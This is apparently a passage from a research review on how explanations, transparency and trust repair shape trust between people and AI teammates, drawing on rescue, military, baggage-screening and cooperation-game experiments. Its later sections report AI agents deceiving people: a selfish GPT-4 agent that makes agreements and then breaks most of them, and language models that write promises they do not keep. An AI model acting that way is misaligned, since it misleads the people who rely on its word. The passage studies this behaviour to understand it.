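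The second experiment tested people while they played. Novices performed better with extra information, but the full tree overloaded them. Experts performed worse with extra information. Paleja and colleagues conclude that attending to the explanations hurt experts more than understanding the agent better helped them. An explanation that teaches observers something can still slow down players, because they have to read it while playing, whereas participants in the first experiment were only watching.

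Other experiments found no increase in workload, partly because their messages took less effort to follow than reading a decision tree while building a house. Kox's robot spoke one sentence, and Eloy's agent showed a short text for each pin.

Working with an agent that doesn't explain itself can also take more effort, because the person has to work out its reasons alone. Eloy and colleagues measured blood oxygen in the students' brains and found more activity in areas associated with mental demand when the agent gave no reasons. The students' ratings of mental demand did not differ significantly, so the evidence is weak. An explanation is likely to reduce workload only if reading it takes less effort than doing without it, and experts may already know most of what it contains.

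### How closely the partners work together

In the Delft University of Technology dissertation *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) examined whether the value of a message depends on how people and agents divide the work. Verhagen defines transparency as disclosing information and explainability as clarifying it. In simulated tasks, interdependence between people and agents changed how transparency and explanations affected teamwork.

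If the firefighter and the robot have to lift a beam together, she needs to know when it will lift and whether it can hold its end. If they are searching separate floors, the same messages only interrupt her. Two experiments with the same explanations can therefore produce different results if people and agents act jointly in one and work separately in the other.

Verhagen also found initial evidence that joint actions help people calibrate their trust more accurately, possibly because a person who acts together with an agent observes its performance directly. The firefighter will notice if the robot's grip slips, even if the robot has no display. Close cooperation may thus give people some of the information that designers expect transparency to provide.

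An agent's reasons can be especially useful when the person can direct it. In an example from Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, an agent tells its operator that it has planned around three constraints. If the operator knows from other reports that one constraint no longer matters, they can tell the agent to ignore it.

Explanations can also change whom people hold responsible. In Verhagen's work on morally sensitive decisions, people took on more moral responsibility when agents explained the potential consequences. A trust questionnaire alone would not measure this effect. People also preferred being more involved to giving the agents more autonomy.

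### Agents that communicate their trust in people

An agent can also estimate how far it should rely on its human partner, which researchers call *artificial trust*. *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* (Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of communicating this estimate. The 120 participants, mostly young people with a background in computer science, each played a ten-minute search-and-rescue game with a simulated robot. Only some of the victims and obstacles required both players.

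The robot kept separate scores for searching rooms, removing obstacles and rescuing victims. For each task, it added its belief that the person could do the task to its belief that she would:

trust = competence + willingness.

Both beliefs started at zero, and the sum could range from −1 to 1. The robot raised or lowered a belief by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, depending on how important the action was. For example, a false report of a critically injured victim lowered both beliefs by 0.4. The willingness score also accounted for people's preference for easier tasks. The robot acted on its trust only after it had enough consistent observations to be confident in that trust. If it did not trust the person to remove obstacles, it might clear the stones itself.

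One group of participants received ordinary messages about the robot's actions but no information about its trust. The other five groups received information about the robot's trust in different forms.

| What the robot added | Trust in the robot (1–5) | Robot's final belief in the person's competence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.66 | 0.66 |
| A short text with reasons at each change | 4.12 | 0.80 |
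| A live bar chart without reasons | No significant difference from nothing | 0.80 |
| Live charts with reasons | 4.24 | No significant difference from nothing |
| Occasional written summaries with reasons | 4.09 | No significant difference from nothing |
| Occasional charts with reasons | 4.10 | 0.82 |

All four versions with reasons raised trust significantly compared with no information about artificial trust, but the bar chart did not. However, the five versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that reasons worked better than the bar chart. Different students designed the versions, so they varied in more than form and timing.

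The robot's trust in people was high in every group, so participants mostly received good news. They may have trusted the robot more because it explained its decisions, or because it thanked them and said that its trust in them had increased. The experiment provides little evidence about how people would react to a robot that distrusts them.

A smaller experiment suggests that telling people how much an agent trusts them (its "artificial trust") adds little if the agent already explains its behaviour. In *The Impact of Explanations of Artificial Trust on Human-Agent Teamwork*, a master's thesis at Delft, Guan (2024) compared two groups, with 40 participants in all. For one group, the agent explained only its behaviour. For the other, it also explained how much it trusted the person and how this affected its decisions. The groups did not differ significantly in trust, satisfaction with the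 explanations or team performance. Centeio Jorge and colleagues compared their explanations with an agent that gave no reasons, so their result may be due to people getting reasons rather than learning about the robot's trust. With only 40 participants, though, Guan could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Effects on reliance and performance

The evidence that explanations change what people do is much weaker than the evidence that they change trust ratings. In the triad experiment, Eloy and colleagues measured reliance by how many of the agent's 12 pins each student left in place. Students left an average of 0.34 fewer pins in place when transparency was low, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.092). The reported standard error gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 fewer pins to almost no change, so any effect was probably smaller than one pin per round.

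Reliance also fell by 0.11 pins per round, or nearly 0.8 pins from the first round to the last, although trust in the agent did not change significantly. The students may have become better at spotting more useful places for pins, or quicker at moving them, either of which would reduce reliance without reducing trust.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues recorded how often people took up tasks the robot suggested, and found no significant differences between the groups. Kox's participants had to follow the robot whether they trusted it or not, so the experiment could not measure reliance. Hauptman and colleagues based their conclusions about trust on ratings. Therefore, none of these four experiments shows that an explanation led people to rely more on a teammate.

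The results for team performance are mixed. Explanations helped novices and hindered experts in Minecraft, and made no significant difference in Guan's experiment. In the trust-communication experiment, the robot's estimate of people's competence was higher in three of the groups that saw its trust, including the group with only the bar chart. People in these groups may have worked better, or they may have learned what raised the robot's trust score. The score rose, for example, when a person announced which area she was about to search, which gave players who noticed this a reason to send more such messages, whether or not they helped the rescue.

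### Helping people check or persuading them

Explanations that merely persuade should raise trust in an unreliable teammate as much as in a reliable one. The triad experiment comes close to testing this, because the agent gave reasons both when it was reliable and when it was not. Eloy and colleagues found no significant interaction between transparency and reliability, so they had no clear evidence that the agent's reasons raised trust more when it was reliable.

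This result is consistent with persuasion but does not establish it. An experiment with 38 people has little chance of detecting a modest interaction. The agent also showed how certain it was about each pin. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues point out that an unreliable agent can earn trust by showing when it is uncertain, because people learn that it signals its limits. Higher trust in such an agent may then be reasonable, provided that people heed its warnings.

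Kox's experiment gives another reason to suspect persuasion. Participants could not check the robot's claim that the river had dried up, because they could not see the river. Half of them later learned that the riverbed had not dried out completely and that quicksand blocked the way. Kox and colleagues found no evidence that the benefit of the explanation depended on this outcome. On average, the robot that had explained itself still scored 0.8 points higher at the end. The explanation seems to have protected trust about as well when it turned out to be wrong as when it turned out to be right.

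However, the mission's outcome changed the robot's final ratings twice as much as the explanation did. Ratings were 1.6 points higher when the mission succeeded than when it failed. Within one mission, an explanation can preserve trust that a failure then reduces. Experiments that follow trust through repeated errors could test whether people would discount the robot's next explanation after such a failure.

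Most evidence that transparency helps people check what an AI does comes from displays of uncertainty, such as the one in Mercado's experiment, which helped people reject wrong advice. Eloy and colleagues describe a study by Kunze and colleagues in which a simulated heartbeat showed how certain an automated driving system was. Drivers who saw it took over significantly faster before a collision. Eloy and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. Trust that came from reliability made people rely on the swarm more, while trust that came from transparency led them to reject more of its wrong recommendations.

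If the robot reports how uncertain it is about each room, the firefighter can open the three doors where it is least sure and walk past the rest. A general reason, such as "the sensors found nobody", is the same at every door, but it may still help her if she knows when the sensors fail. Expertise could therefore make an explanation more useful.

The teammates in these experiments mostly gave fixed messages, and Kox's participants could not ask the robot anything. Kox and colleagues expect language models to make two-way conversation possible and help people better understand a robot's decisions. But language models can also write fluent answers that are wrong, and in the planning experiment by He and colleagues, flawed plans convinced most participants.

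## Studies that follow trust through errors and repair

In many experiments on explanation, people report their trust only once, after a task. Suppose the firefighter rates her trust in the robot 5 out of 7 at the end of the day. Her trust may have been at that level since the morning, or she may have lost all confidence in the robot at noon, spent an hour searching every room again, and then slowly regained it. A single rating doesn't distinguish these cases, even though she worked with the robot very differently in each.

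A *trust violation* is an error or breach that lowers trust, and *trust repair* is what the AI then does to restore it. Researchers have to measure trust before the violation, after it and after the attempted repair, and also assess whether the AI deserved to be trusted again. For example, if the robot still misreads dusty rooms, an apology that leads the firefighter to rely on its marks there makes her trust less accurate.

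### A model in which failures weigh more than successes

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a person's trust after each trial with a beta distribution, which is a probability distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, determine its shape. They work like running totals of the evidence for and against the AI, and the expected level of trust is

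α / (α + β).

Each success adds a weight w_s to α, and each failure adds a weight w_f to β. People can differ in both weights and in their starting values of α and β.

Suppose the firefighter starts with α = 3 and β = 2, so her trust is 0.6. Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 3 to β. The robot marks five rooms and gets the third one wrong.

| Trial | Result | α | β | Trust | Change |
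|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3 | 2 | 0.600 | |
| 1 | Success | 4 | 2 | 0.667 | +0.067 |
| 2 | Success | 5 | 2 | 0.714 | +0.048 |
| 3 | Failure | 5 | 5 | 0.500 | −0.214 |
| 4 | Success | 6 | 5 | 0.545 | +0.045 |
| 5 | Success | 7 | 5 | 0.583 | +0.038 |

The robot is right four times out of five, but she ends up trusting it slightly less than at the start. After the failure, the robot would need eight successes in a row to bring her trust back above 0.714. If she gave failures and successes the same weight, her trust would end at 0.7.

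The unequal weights also lower her trust in the long run. With a robot that is right 80% of the time, her trust would settle at about 0.57, compared with 0.8 under equal weights. That is too pessimistic if trust means her estimate of how often the robot is right. But if trust means her willingness to depend on the robot, counting failures more heavily may be sensible, since missing a victim does far more harm than a correct mark does good.

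In this model, each new success or failure changes trust less as evidence accumulates. A failure after 20 successes would lower her trust by 0.10, less than half as much as the failure in the table. But the final level depends only on the number of successes and failures, not their order. For real people, the order probably matters. *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Nourani and colleagues in which people who first saw an AI make correct predictions were more likely to rely on it too much, while those who first saw wrong ones tended to disregard it.

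The model also does not include apologies or explanations. One could add them by letting an apology either raise α, as a success does, or reduce the weight of the failure. Raising α would treat the apology as evidence of good performance, although the AI had not performed any better. Reducing the weight of the failure can be justified if the AI gives a reason to think the failure will not happen again.

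### Three errors in a row at a baggage scanner

Wang and colleagues showed 280 people in the United States 39 simulated X-ray images of baggage. An image-recognition system marked guns, knives, tools and other forbidden objects. It was right about the first 12 bags, wrong about the next three and right about the last 24. The researchers altered its output to create the three errors and chose bags that people could easily judge for themselves. Participants said whether they agreed with the system, and could then open the bag to check, which took ten seconds. They earned 15 cents for each bag they got right and had 30 minutes in all.

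Participants' agreement with the system fell sharply during the errors and then recovered. Among the 121 participants who saw either an explanation with every bag or none, the odds of agreeing were about 73 times as high before the errors as during them, and about 87 times as high after the errors as during them. Participants also filled in a trust questionnaire before the first bag and after the last. On nearly every item, those who had seen explanations rated the system more favourably at the end than at the start. Anyone who had only these two ratings would miss the drop during the errors and conclude that trust simply grew.

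Nobody rated the system just before the errors, so the ratings do not show whether trust recovered fully. With the firefighter's starting values and weights, the beta model puts trust at 0.60 at the start, 0.88 after 12 successes, 0.58 after three failures and 0.78 after 24 more successes. Trust in the model therefore ends well above its starting point but below its peak, and this partial recovery fits the questionnaire results as well as a full one would.

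Agreement is also an imperfect measure of trust here. Participants could see that a bag contained no knife, so they could reject that one result without trusting the system less overall. How often they opened bags comes closer to measuring how much they checked the system. While the system was making errors, participants opened more bags after false alarms, in which it reported an object that was not there, than after misses, in which it failed to report one that was (odds ratio 3.4). This difference disappeared once the system was accurate again.

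The two kinds of explanation had different effects while the system was wrong. Some participants saw a *saliency map*, which highlighted the parts of the image that had most influenced the system. Others saw two similar objects from its training images. During the errors, the odds of agreeing with the system were 0.3 times as high with the map as with the similar objects, and participants with the map made more accurate decisions. A map can reveal that the system relied on the wrong part of the image, whereas a picture of a real knife next to a supposed one mainly makes the mistake more plausible, especially as the system showed examples only of the class it had predicted.

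Participants who had experienced misses rated the system as less harmful and as having more integrity than those who had experienced false alarms, even though a miss at an airport is more dangerous. They also agreed with it slightly more often afterwards (odds ratio 1.2). Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanations were responsible, because the system gave visual ones only when it had detected something. After a miss, participants read only that the system had found nothing. After a false alarm, they saw a concrete reason for the error, which gave them better evidence that the system's reasoning was poor. The greater danger of a miss was also not reflected in participants' pay, since failing to correct either error cost them 15 cents.

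Participants who received explanations only on request reported trusting the system more than those who received one with every bag, but they were not significantly more accurate and did not agree with the system significantly more often.

The recovery in this experiment was largely justified. Wang and colleagues had told participants that the system was 84.7% accurate, and it got 36 of the 39 bags right (92%). But agreement would have recovered just as easily if the system had remained unreliable on some rare kind of bag that did not appear among the last 24.

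### Trust over several days and weeks

A half-hour session may be too short for people to form settled opinions. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (Fer, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) followed 53 people through five sessions, with two days between sessions. In each session, participants searched 30 images for soldiers. For each image, they made a first decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 before the first image and after every ten images, which gave 20 ratings per person.

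Participants did not learn how they had done until the next day, when all three groups were told how they ranked among the participants. One group also received scores for themselves, the AI and their final decisions. Another also saw six of the previous day's images with the correct answers and the AI's explanation. The third group received no other feedback. Delayed feedback is common in military work, where people may not know during a mission whether the AI was right.

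Fer and colleagues then trained several statistical models to predict the ratings. The best was a decision tree, which explained about 70% of the variation and was typically off by 0.65 points. They removed each predictor in turn to see how much it contributed. Without the participant's first rating, the explained variation fell from 70% to 52%, and without the participant's identity it fell to 61%. Removing any other predictor, such as the type of feedback or how often the person had followed the AI, changed it by little more than two percentage points.

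People thus seem to have lasting differences in how much they trust the same kind of system. In the beta model, a person whose trust is this stable starts with a lot of evidence already counted. If the firefighter started with α = 30 and β = 20, her trust would again be 0.6, but the failure in the third trial would lower it by only 0.03. Someone who holds on to a first impression this firmly will have well-calibrated trust only if that impression happened to be right.

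This conclusion needs some caution. Fer and colleagues excluded ratings from the first session, when trust forms, from the training data because those ratings varied so much. The tree could also learn the habits of individual participants, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would predict a new person's trust. The measures comparing the AI's errors with the participant's applied only to the groups that received the relevant feedback, so it is unsurprising that they added nothing overall.

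Zafari and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Development and Explainability*, followed 171 people for a week while an assistive system recommended how they should study texts for a quiz. Participants experienced a faulty recommendation as a violation of trust. Those who could call up explanations tended to find the system more trustworthy, even when they did not open them. People who did not open the explanations cannot have learned from them when the system fails. It may still be reasonable for them to think better of a system that lets users inspect its reasons, but developers could gain the same trust by offering useless explanations.

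### Explaining, apologising and warning beforehand

*Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Twente, compares ways for an AI to limit the damage an error does to trust. In its military scenarios, a robot or drone gives correct advice, then fails to warn the participant of a danger, and later gives advice again. The agents followed scripts, and in some experiments a researcher controlled them from another room. Participants gave their final trust rating before they found out whether the last piece of advice was right, so any recovery in trust came from what the agent said or from time passing without another incident, not from evidence that its advice had improved.

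| Experiment | Participants | Scale | Before the error | After the error | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot misses an enemy | 66, mostly students | 1–7 | 5.06 | 4.01 | 4.44 |
| Drone misses a danger in a building | 64 civilians | 1–6 | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 |
| The same drone | 65 military personnel | 1–6 | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 |

These averages cover everyone in each experiment, including people who received no apology. Trust recovered only partly in all three.

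In the experiment with the missed enemy, the robot always admitted that its advice had been wrong. Depending on the participant, it also explained the error (the enemy was carrying an ally's weapon), expressed regret ("I am really sorry"), did both, or did neither. Trust rose most clearly among people who heard both (p < 0.001). It rose less clearly with regret alone (p = 0.056) and did not rise significantly with the explanation alone or with neither.

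Kox concludes that regret was crucial, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. After the error but before any apology, participants who would later hear both regret and an explanation already trusted the robot less than those who would hear only one. A group that scores unusually low by chance tends to score higher the next time, with or without an apology. People who heard neither regret nor an explanation finished with more trust than those who heard both, so the apology would look harmful if judged only by final trust, even though it looks helpful when judged by the rise in trust after the error.

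Participants' stated willingness to follow the robot's advice fell from 6.09 to 4.43 on a seven-point scale, and neither regret nor an explanation in the apology made a significant difference. This drop was not entirely rational. The robot had missed an enemy when it advised participants to move forward, but its next message warned that it had detected enemies and advised them to take shelter. If a robot overlooks enemies, people have little reason to ignore its alarms. An explanation might have helped participants separate the two kinds of advice.

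The drone experiments tested a warning before the error and an apology that combined regret with an explanation. Each participant watched two searches, each with a different drone. One drone reported only that the next floor was clear, while the other added a certainty level, such as "with 70% certainty". Both drones turned out to be wrong about the second floor.

After the error, civilians trusted the drone that gave percentages more than the other drone, by 0.43 points, though they had trusted the two equally before it. Over the whole search, both civilians and military personnel trusted this drone slightly more, by 0.26 and 0.19 points respectively. The apology made a statistically significant difference only for civilians, whose trust rose by 0.80 points after an apology and by 0.34 without one. Some of the soldiers explained afterwards that colleagues might say "I was wrong" but would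 rarely say "I am sorry". However, Kox analysed the two groups separately, so the apology's effect may have been the same size in both even though it was significant in only one.

Of these methods, warning beforehand seems most likely to improve calibration. A drone that is 70% certain should be wrong three times in ten, so one error is no reason to abandon it. But the trust it keeps is justified only if its percentages are accurate, and participants could not learn that from three pieces of advice. They would have trusted the drone just as much if it had invented the percentages. Over 100 rooms marked with "70% certainty", the firefighter could check whether about 70 of the marks were right, but she could not check an expression of regret in this way.

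### Errors and deliberate choices

An explanation can also give people a good reason to trust an AI less. In another of Kox's experiments, 44 students went on two missions with a partner that led them close to an explosive. In one mission, the partner explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the danger, and in the other, that it had chosen the quickest route because the team was losing time. Participants rated the partner's ability, *benevolence* (whether it acted in their interest) and *integrity* (whether it was honest and kept to its principles) on five-point scales.

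| Explanation | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Weak sensor | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Weak sensor | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Chose the faster route | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Chose the faster route | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Chose the faster route | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

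Much of this pattern is reasonable. Someone who learns that a partner put her at risk by accident has no reason to doubt its intentions. If she learns that it knowingly put speed before her safety, she should expect it to do so again, and the further fall in its perceived benevolence makes her trust more accurate. A designer would be wrong to count the explanation that told her this as a failed repair.

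The recovery in perceived ability after the first explanation is harder to justify, because the partner had just said that its sensor was too weak and nobody had replaced it. Some participants seem to have distinguished the partner from its equipment and judged that it had made a sensible decision with bad information. That may be fair to a human soldier with a faulty detector, but anyone who follows the partner into the next minefield depends on the detector too. The sensor explanation also included the admission "I failed to advise you correctly", which the other explanation lacked, and this may explain part of the difference between them.

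Half of the students had a human partner and half had a robot, with a researcher controlling both characters. Trust developed in much the same way for the two groups. This result may not apply to human teammates outside a game, because the two characters behaved almost identically and participants could hardly interact with either.

### What happens when the errors continue

None of these experiments by Kox has the same partner fail again after its apology. In the last one, participants went on a second mission, supposedly with a different partner of the same kind, and on average trusted it less than the first partner. They seem to have carried over some of their disappointment, which is sensible only if the two robots share a design.

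In a pilot study with 60 people, Wang and colleagues compared one error with three in a row. Agreement fell further after three errors but returned to its earlier level in both cases. People may therefore tolerate a short run of mistakes if a long run of correct results follows. That would make them more forgiving than the players in Han and colleagues' formal model, who never trust a partner again after catching one defection.

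Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, had participants work with a robot that made several mistakes and responded to them with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of the four fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Denials worked worst, and the other three worked about equally well. This is reassuring for calibration, since a robot that keeps making mistakes should not regain full trust through words alone. In the beta model, repair is incomplete because failures add up. The model cannot represent the possibility that a second apology is worth less because the first turned out to mean nothing.

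Trust sometimes returns even after an AI teammate has behaved unethically. In one experiment, it was back at its first-mission level by the third mission. This recovery would be justified if the teammate had stopped acting unethically, but the trust ratings would look the same if it had continued and people had merely got used to its behaviour.

To separate these cases, an experimenter could give two groups the same faulty robot and the same apology, then repair the fault for only one group. Both groups should trust their robot about equally just after the apology, because they have the same information. If their trust is well calibrated, it should diverge over the following rounds, and the group with the unrepaired robot should go back to opening doors in the kind of room where it failed. The apology has done more harm if this group takes longer to do so.

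## Cooperation games between people and machines

In most of the team tasks described so far, the person and the AI shared a goal, so people mainly had to judge whether the AI was competent. To study conflicts of interest, researchers have people play social dilemma games with machines. Each player earns points, which in several of these experiments were worth money, and can gain at the partner's expense. A player who cooperates may end up with the lowest payoff, a risk that people don't take when they only say they would cooperate.

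### Three things a partner can reveal

A machine partner can be "transparent" in three ways that are easy to confuse.

| What the player learns | Example | Tested over repeated rounds with the same partner? |
|---|---|---|
| That the partner is a machine | "You are playing with a bot" | Yes, for 50 rounds or more |
| What the partner intends to do | "Let's both cooperate" | Yes, but with the machine's identity hidden |
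| Why the partner made an earlier move | "I defected because you did" | Not separately from other messages |

Under this report's definitions, announcing an intention is transparency and giving the reason for a past move is explanation. Telling a player that their partner is a machine is neither, because the player may still have no idea what it will do. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) similarly distinguishes disclosing how a machine makes decisions from disclosing that it is a machine.

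### Announcing intentions

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, wanted an algorithm that could cooperate with people in many different games. They compared 25 existing algorithms and chose the best, S++, which switches between simple strategies. S++ keeps a target, α, for its average payoff per round. It considers only strategies that could reach the target, follows one of them for m rounds and then updates the target:

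new α = λ^m × α + (1 − λ^m) × R.

Here R is the algorithm's average payoff over those m rounds, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose each player receives 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If the target starts at 3 and λ^m is 0.9, it falls to 2.8 after m rounds of mutual defection. Repeated low payoffs therefore reduce the payoff the algorithm will accept.

S++ learned to cooperate with copies of itself but not with people. In four games of at least 50 rounds each, a person and S++ cooperated with each other in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either.

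Crandall and colleagues then let players exchange messages from a fixed list before each round. The new version of the algorithm, S#, chose its messages according to the strategy it was following. Under one strategy, S# proposes a plan and threatens to punish any departure from it. If the partner defects and profits, S# announces the punishment and defects until she has earned less than she would have by keeping to the plan. When a lone defector earns 5, this takes two rounds of mutual defection, because the first only cancels her 2-point gain. S# then sends a message forgiving her and proposes cooperation again.

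The three studies had 220 participants in total. In the last one, 66 people played three games with each other and with S#, without knowing whether their partner was human or a machine. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken (also called Snowdrift) and the Alternator Game, in which players do best by taking turns. Messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether the pair was two people or a person and S#. Participants' ratings of S# and human partners did not differ significantly for intelligence, clear intentions or useful messages, and many participants could not tell them apart.

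Pairs of S# cooperated more than pairs of people or pairs of a person and S#. The paired copies of S# usually did what they said they would and kept cooperating once they had started, whereas many people broke off cooperation or failed to keep their word. Crandall and colleagues estimated that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had been equally honest and loyal.

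The final study does not show which messages helped, because S# also praised and threatened its partners and took account of their proposals. An earlier version that ignored replies earned more in games with people when it could send messages, so announcements may help even when the machine does not respond to its partner. S# came closest to explaining its behaviour when it said that it was punishing a defection, but Crandall and colleagues did not test this kind of message separately.

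### Knowing that the partner is a machine

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tested disclosure without messages. They paired 698 people recruited online with either a human or S++ for at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. About half learned the truth about their partner, and the rest received false information. This design separates the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of the label.

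Participants cooperated in 46% of their decisions with bots and 41% with humans. Cooperation with humans declined during the game, while cooperation with bots stayed fairly steady. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, which was enough to cancel the bots' advantage.

Whether the partner was labelled a human or a bot made no significant difference to cooperation in the first round. In the second, the odds of cooperating were about 1.6 times as high with a supposed human as with a supposed bot, and about 2.7 times as high if the partner had cooperated in the first round as if it had defected. The penalty for being labelled a bot did not change significantly over the 50 rounds, so experience with a fairly cooperative bot did not remove it. A further 190 participants read that people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human,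 but they behaved much like those who had not received this advice.

The bot, S++, also adapted. People defected more when they knew they were playing with a bot, so its payoff target fell further, which made it less likely to pursue mutual cooperation. A firefighter who expects little from a machine that adapts in this way may eventually make it less cooperative.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, found a similar penalty with a language model. Their 30 participants each played 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma for cash with partners described as a human, a rule-based AI and a language model. All three were actually GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants cooperated in 54.0% of rounds when told their partner was human, 47.5% when told it was a rule-based AI and 47.7% when told it was a language model. The gap between the supposed human and the AI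 partners came mainly from the 15 men, but the sample is too small to establish whether men and women really differ.

Participants were told that the rule-based AI made interpretable and predictable decisions, but they did not learn its rules. On average, they cooperated no more with it than with the language model.

Jiang and colleagues also report that participants were more willing to restore cooperation with the supposed human than with the language model. This result is hard to interpret because the measure is based on how often the partner cooperated before both sides cooperated again. A higher score could mean that participants welcomed the partner's attempts to cooperate, or that they needed more of them before forgiving it.

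### Fear of the machine and willingness to exploit it

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect, which is distrust in the sense used here. Or they might expect it to cooperate and feel free to take advantage of it. Both reasons lead people to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a low cooperation rate alone does not show which reason they had.

*Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, with over 3,000 participants, that found evidence of distrust. In five two-player games, ChatGPT could make one participant's decision for them, but the money still went to the two people, so anyone who defected took money from a person rather than a machine.

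Participants were less trusting, less fair and less cooperative when they knew that ChatGPT had made their partner's decision. They expected selfish choices, although ChatGPT was usually generous. In the Stag Hunt, they more often chose the hare, the safer option. A player gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator in that game, so this choice suggests fear rather than greed. ChatGPT did poorly in only one game, where both players had to pick the same item from a list without communicating. It rarely picked the most popular item, so participants' distrust was partly justified.

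Participants who were unsure whether ChatGPT was involved behaved as they did with humans. Given the choice, people let ChatGPT decide about 40% of the time, especially when the other player would not know. Participants played each game only once, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have learned that ChatGPT was more generous than they expected.

*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence of exploitation. Its 1,152 participants, all students in China, played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round. Both players sent two free-form messages before choosing whether to cooperate. Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the other player earned 10.

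The partners were either other participants or agents built on GPT-4, one of the most advanced language models when the researchers planned the experiment. The agents differed only in their instructions. The researchers told the cooperative agent to value both players' payoffs, the selfish agent to value only its own, and the fair agent to value both but give its own some priority. Half of the participants knew whether they were playing with humans or machines. Participants rated their partners' trustworthiness from −3 to 3.

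| Partner, identity disclosed | Agreements the partner broke | Agreements participants broke | Rated trustworthiness | Participants' cooperation compared with human partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 45.2% | 45.2% | −0.59 | |
| Fair agent | 9.6% | 56.8% | 1.45 | 3.8 points lower (not significant) |
| Cooperative agent | 0% | 68.2% | 2.42 | 16.9 points lower |
| Selfish agent | 71.7% | 79.2% | −1.42 | 26.5 points lower |

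Participants considered the cooperative agent by far the most trustworthy partner, but broke more than two thirds of their agreements with it. Each time, they gained 10 points and the agent lost 60. Distrust doesn't easily explain this, since they cooperated more with other people, whom they considered rather untrustworthy. People can therefore trust a partner without cooperating, or cooperate without trust, and a designer who raises people's trust in an AI may only make the AI easier to exploit.

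Only the fair agent came close to the level of cooperation between people. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its willingness to withdraw cooperation. Experts who read the agent's reasoning judged that it broke agreements mostly to avoid a risk or an unequal result. Across all three kinds of agent, participants cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises and least with agents that broke many.

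Other differences could explain the fair agent's success, so the experiment doesn't show that a broken promise makes people cooperate. The fair agent reached agreements more often than the other two agents (in 87.5% of rounds, against about 80%), and may have written more persuasive messages. When Wang and colleagues disclosed the partner's identity, they also ran the sessions with humans, cooperative agents and selfish agents in Kunming, but those with fair agents in Xi'an, so differences between the students in the two cities could have contributed to the result.

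The other half of the participants knew only that their partner might be a human or a machine. In this group, the sessions with humans and fair agents both took place in Xi'an, and cooperation differed by only 2.2 points. This is better evidence that the fair agent can match a human partner, but it does not show that the agent can do so when people know for certain that it is a machine. Participants could generally tell the agents from humans, unlike many of those who played with S#, whose messages came from a fixed list. Designers who leave out the label may therefore not avoid the disclosure penalty for long.

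Announcing an intention does not guarantee that an agent will follow it. The selfish agent reached agreements in 79.7% of rounds and then broke most of them. S#'s announcements were useful because they came from the strategy it was about to follow, whereas a language model can write a promise and then not keep it. In a long game, a player could learn to ignore such promises. Wang and colleagues' participants met a new partner each time, so they could learn about a type of agent but could not reward or punish a particular one.

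### How one agent affects trust in the next

People's experience with earlier machines influences how they approach a new one, as Hafızoğlu and Sen (2018) found in *The Effects of Past Experience on Trust in Repeated Human-Agent Teamwork*. Their 200 participants played two games of five rounds, each with a different scripted or trained agent. In each round, the team had to transcribe between 6 and 14 words. The player and the agent each decided how many words to transcribe, without communicating.

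Each word cost the player who transcribed it 1 unit, and the team earned 1.75 units for each word required, shared equally, but only if it completed the task. With a task of t words, a player who did w of them earned

0.875t − w if the team succeeded, and −w if it failed.

In a ten-word task, two players who split the words equally each earned 3.75 units. If one completed seven words to be safe, she earned only 1.75. If the team completed only nine words, both players lost the units they had spent.

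In the first game, some participants had a trustworthy agent that did at least half the work, while others had one that did less than its share at least once. Everyone then played with the same new agent, which tried to predict how many words the participant would do and completed the rest. After one round, those who had started with the trustworthy agent trusted the new one slightly more than the others did (4.33 against 4.11 out of 5). This gap narrowed during the game.

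The difference in behaviour lasted longer than the difference in trust ratings, which nearly disappeared. In the fifth round, participants who had started with the bad agent still did 58% of the work on average, compared with 52% in the other group. Over the whole game, their teams transcribed about twice as many unnecessary words (3.6 against 1.8), and they earned less (10.6 units against 14.5).

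The new agent may have helped sustain this caution. When participants did more than half of the work, it learned to do less, which made it look more like the agent that had let them down. If it had truthfully announced how many words it would do, participants might not have had to guess. Hafızoğlu and Sen also did not compare these participants with a group that had no earlier experience, so they cannot tell whether the good agent raised trust, the bad one lowered it, or both.

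### What players can do about a bad partner

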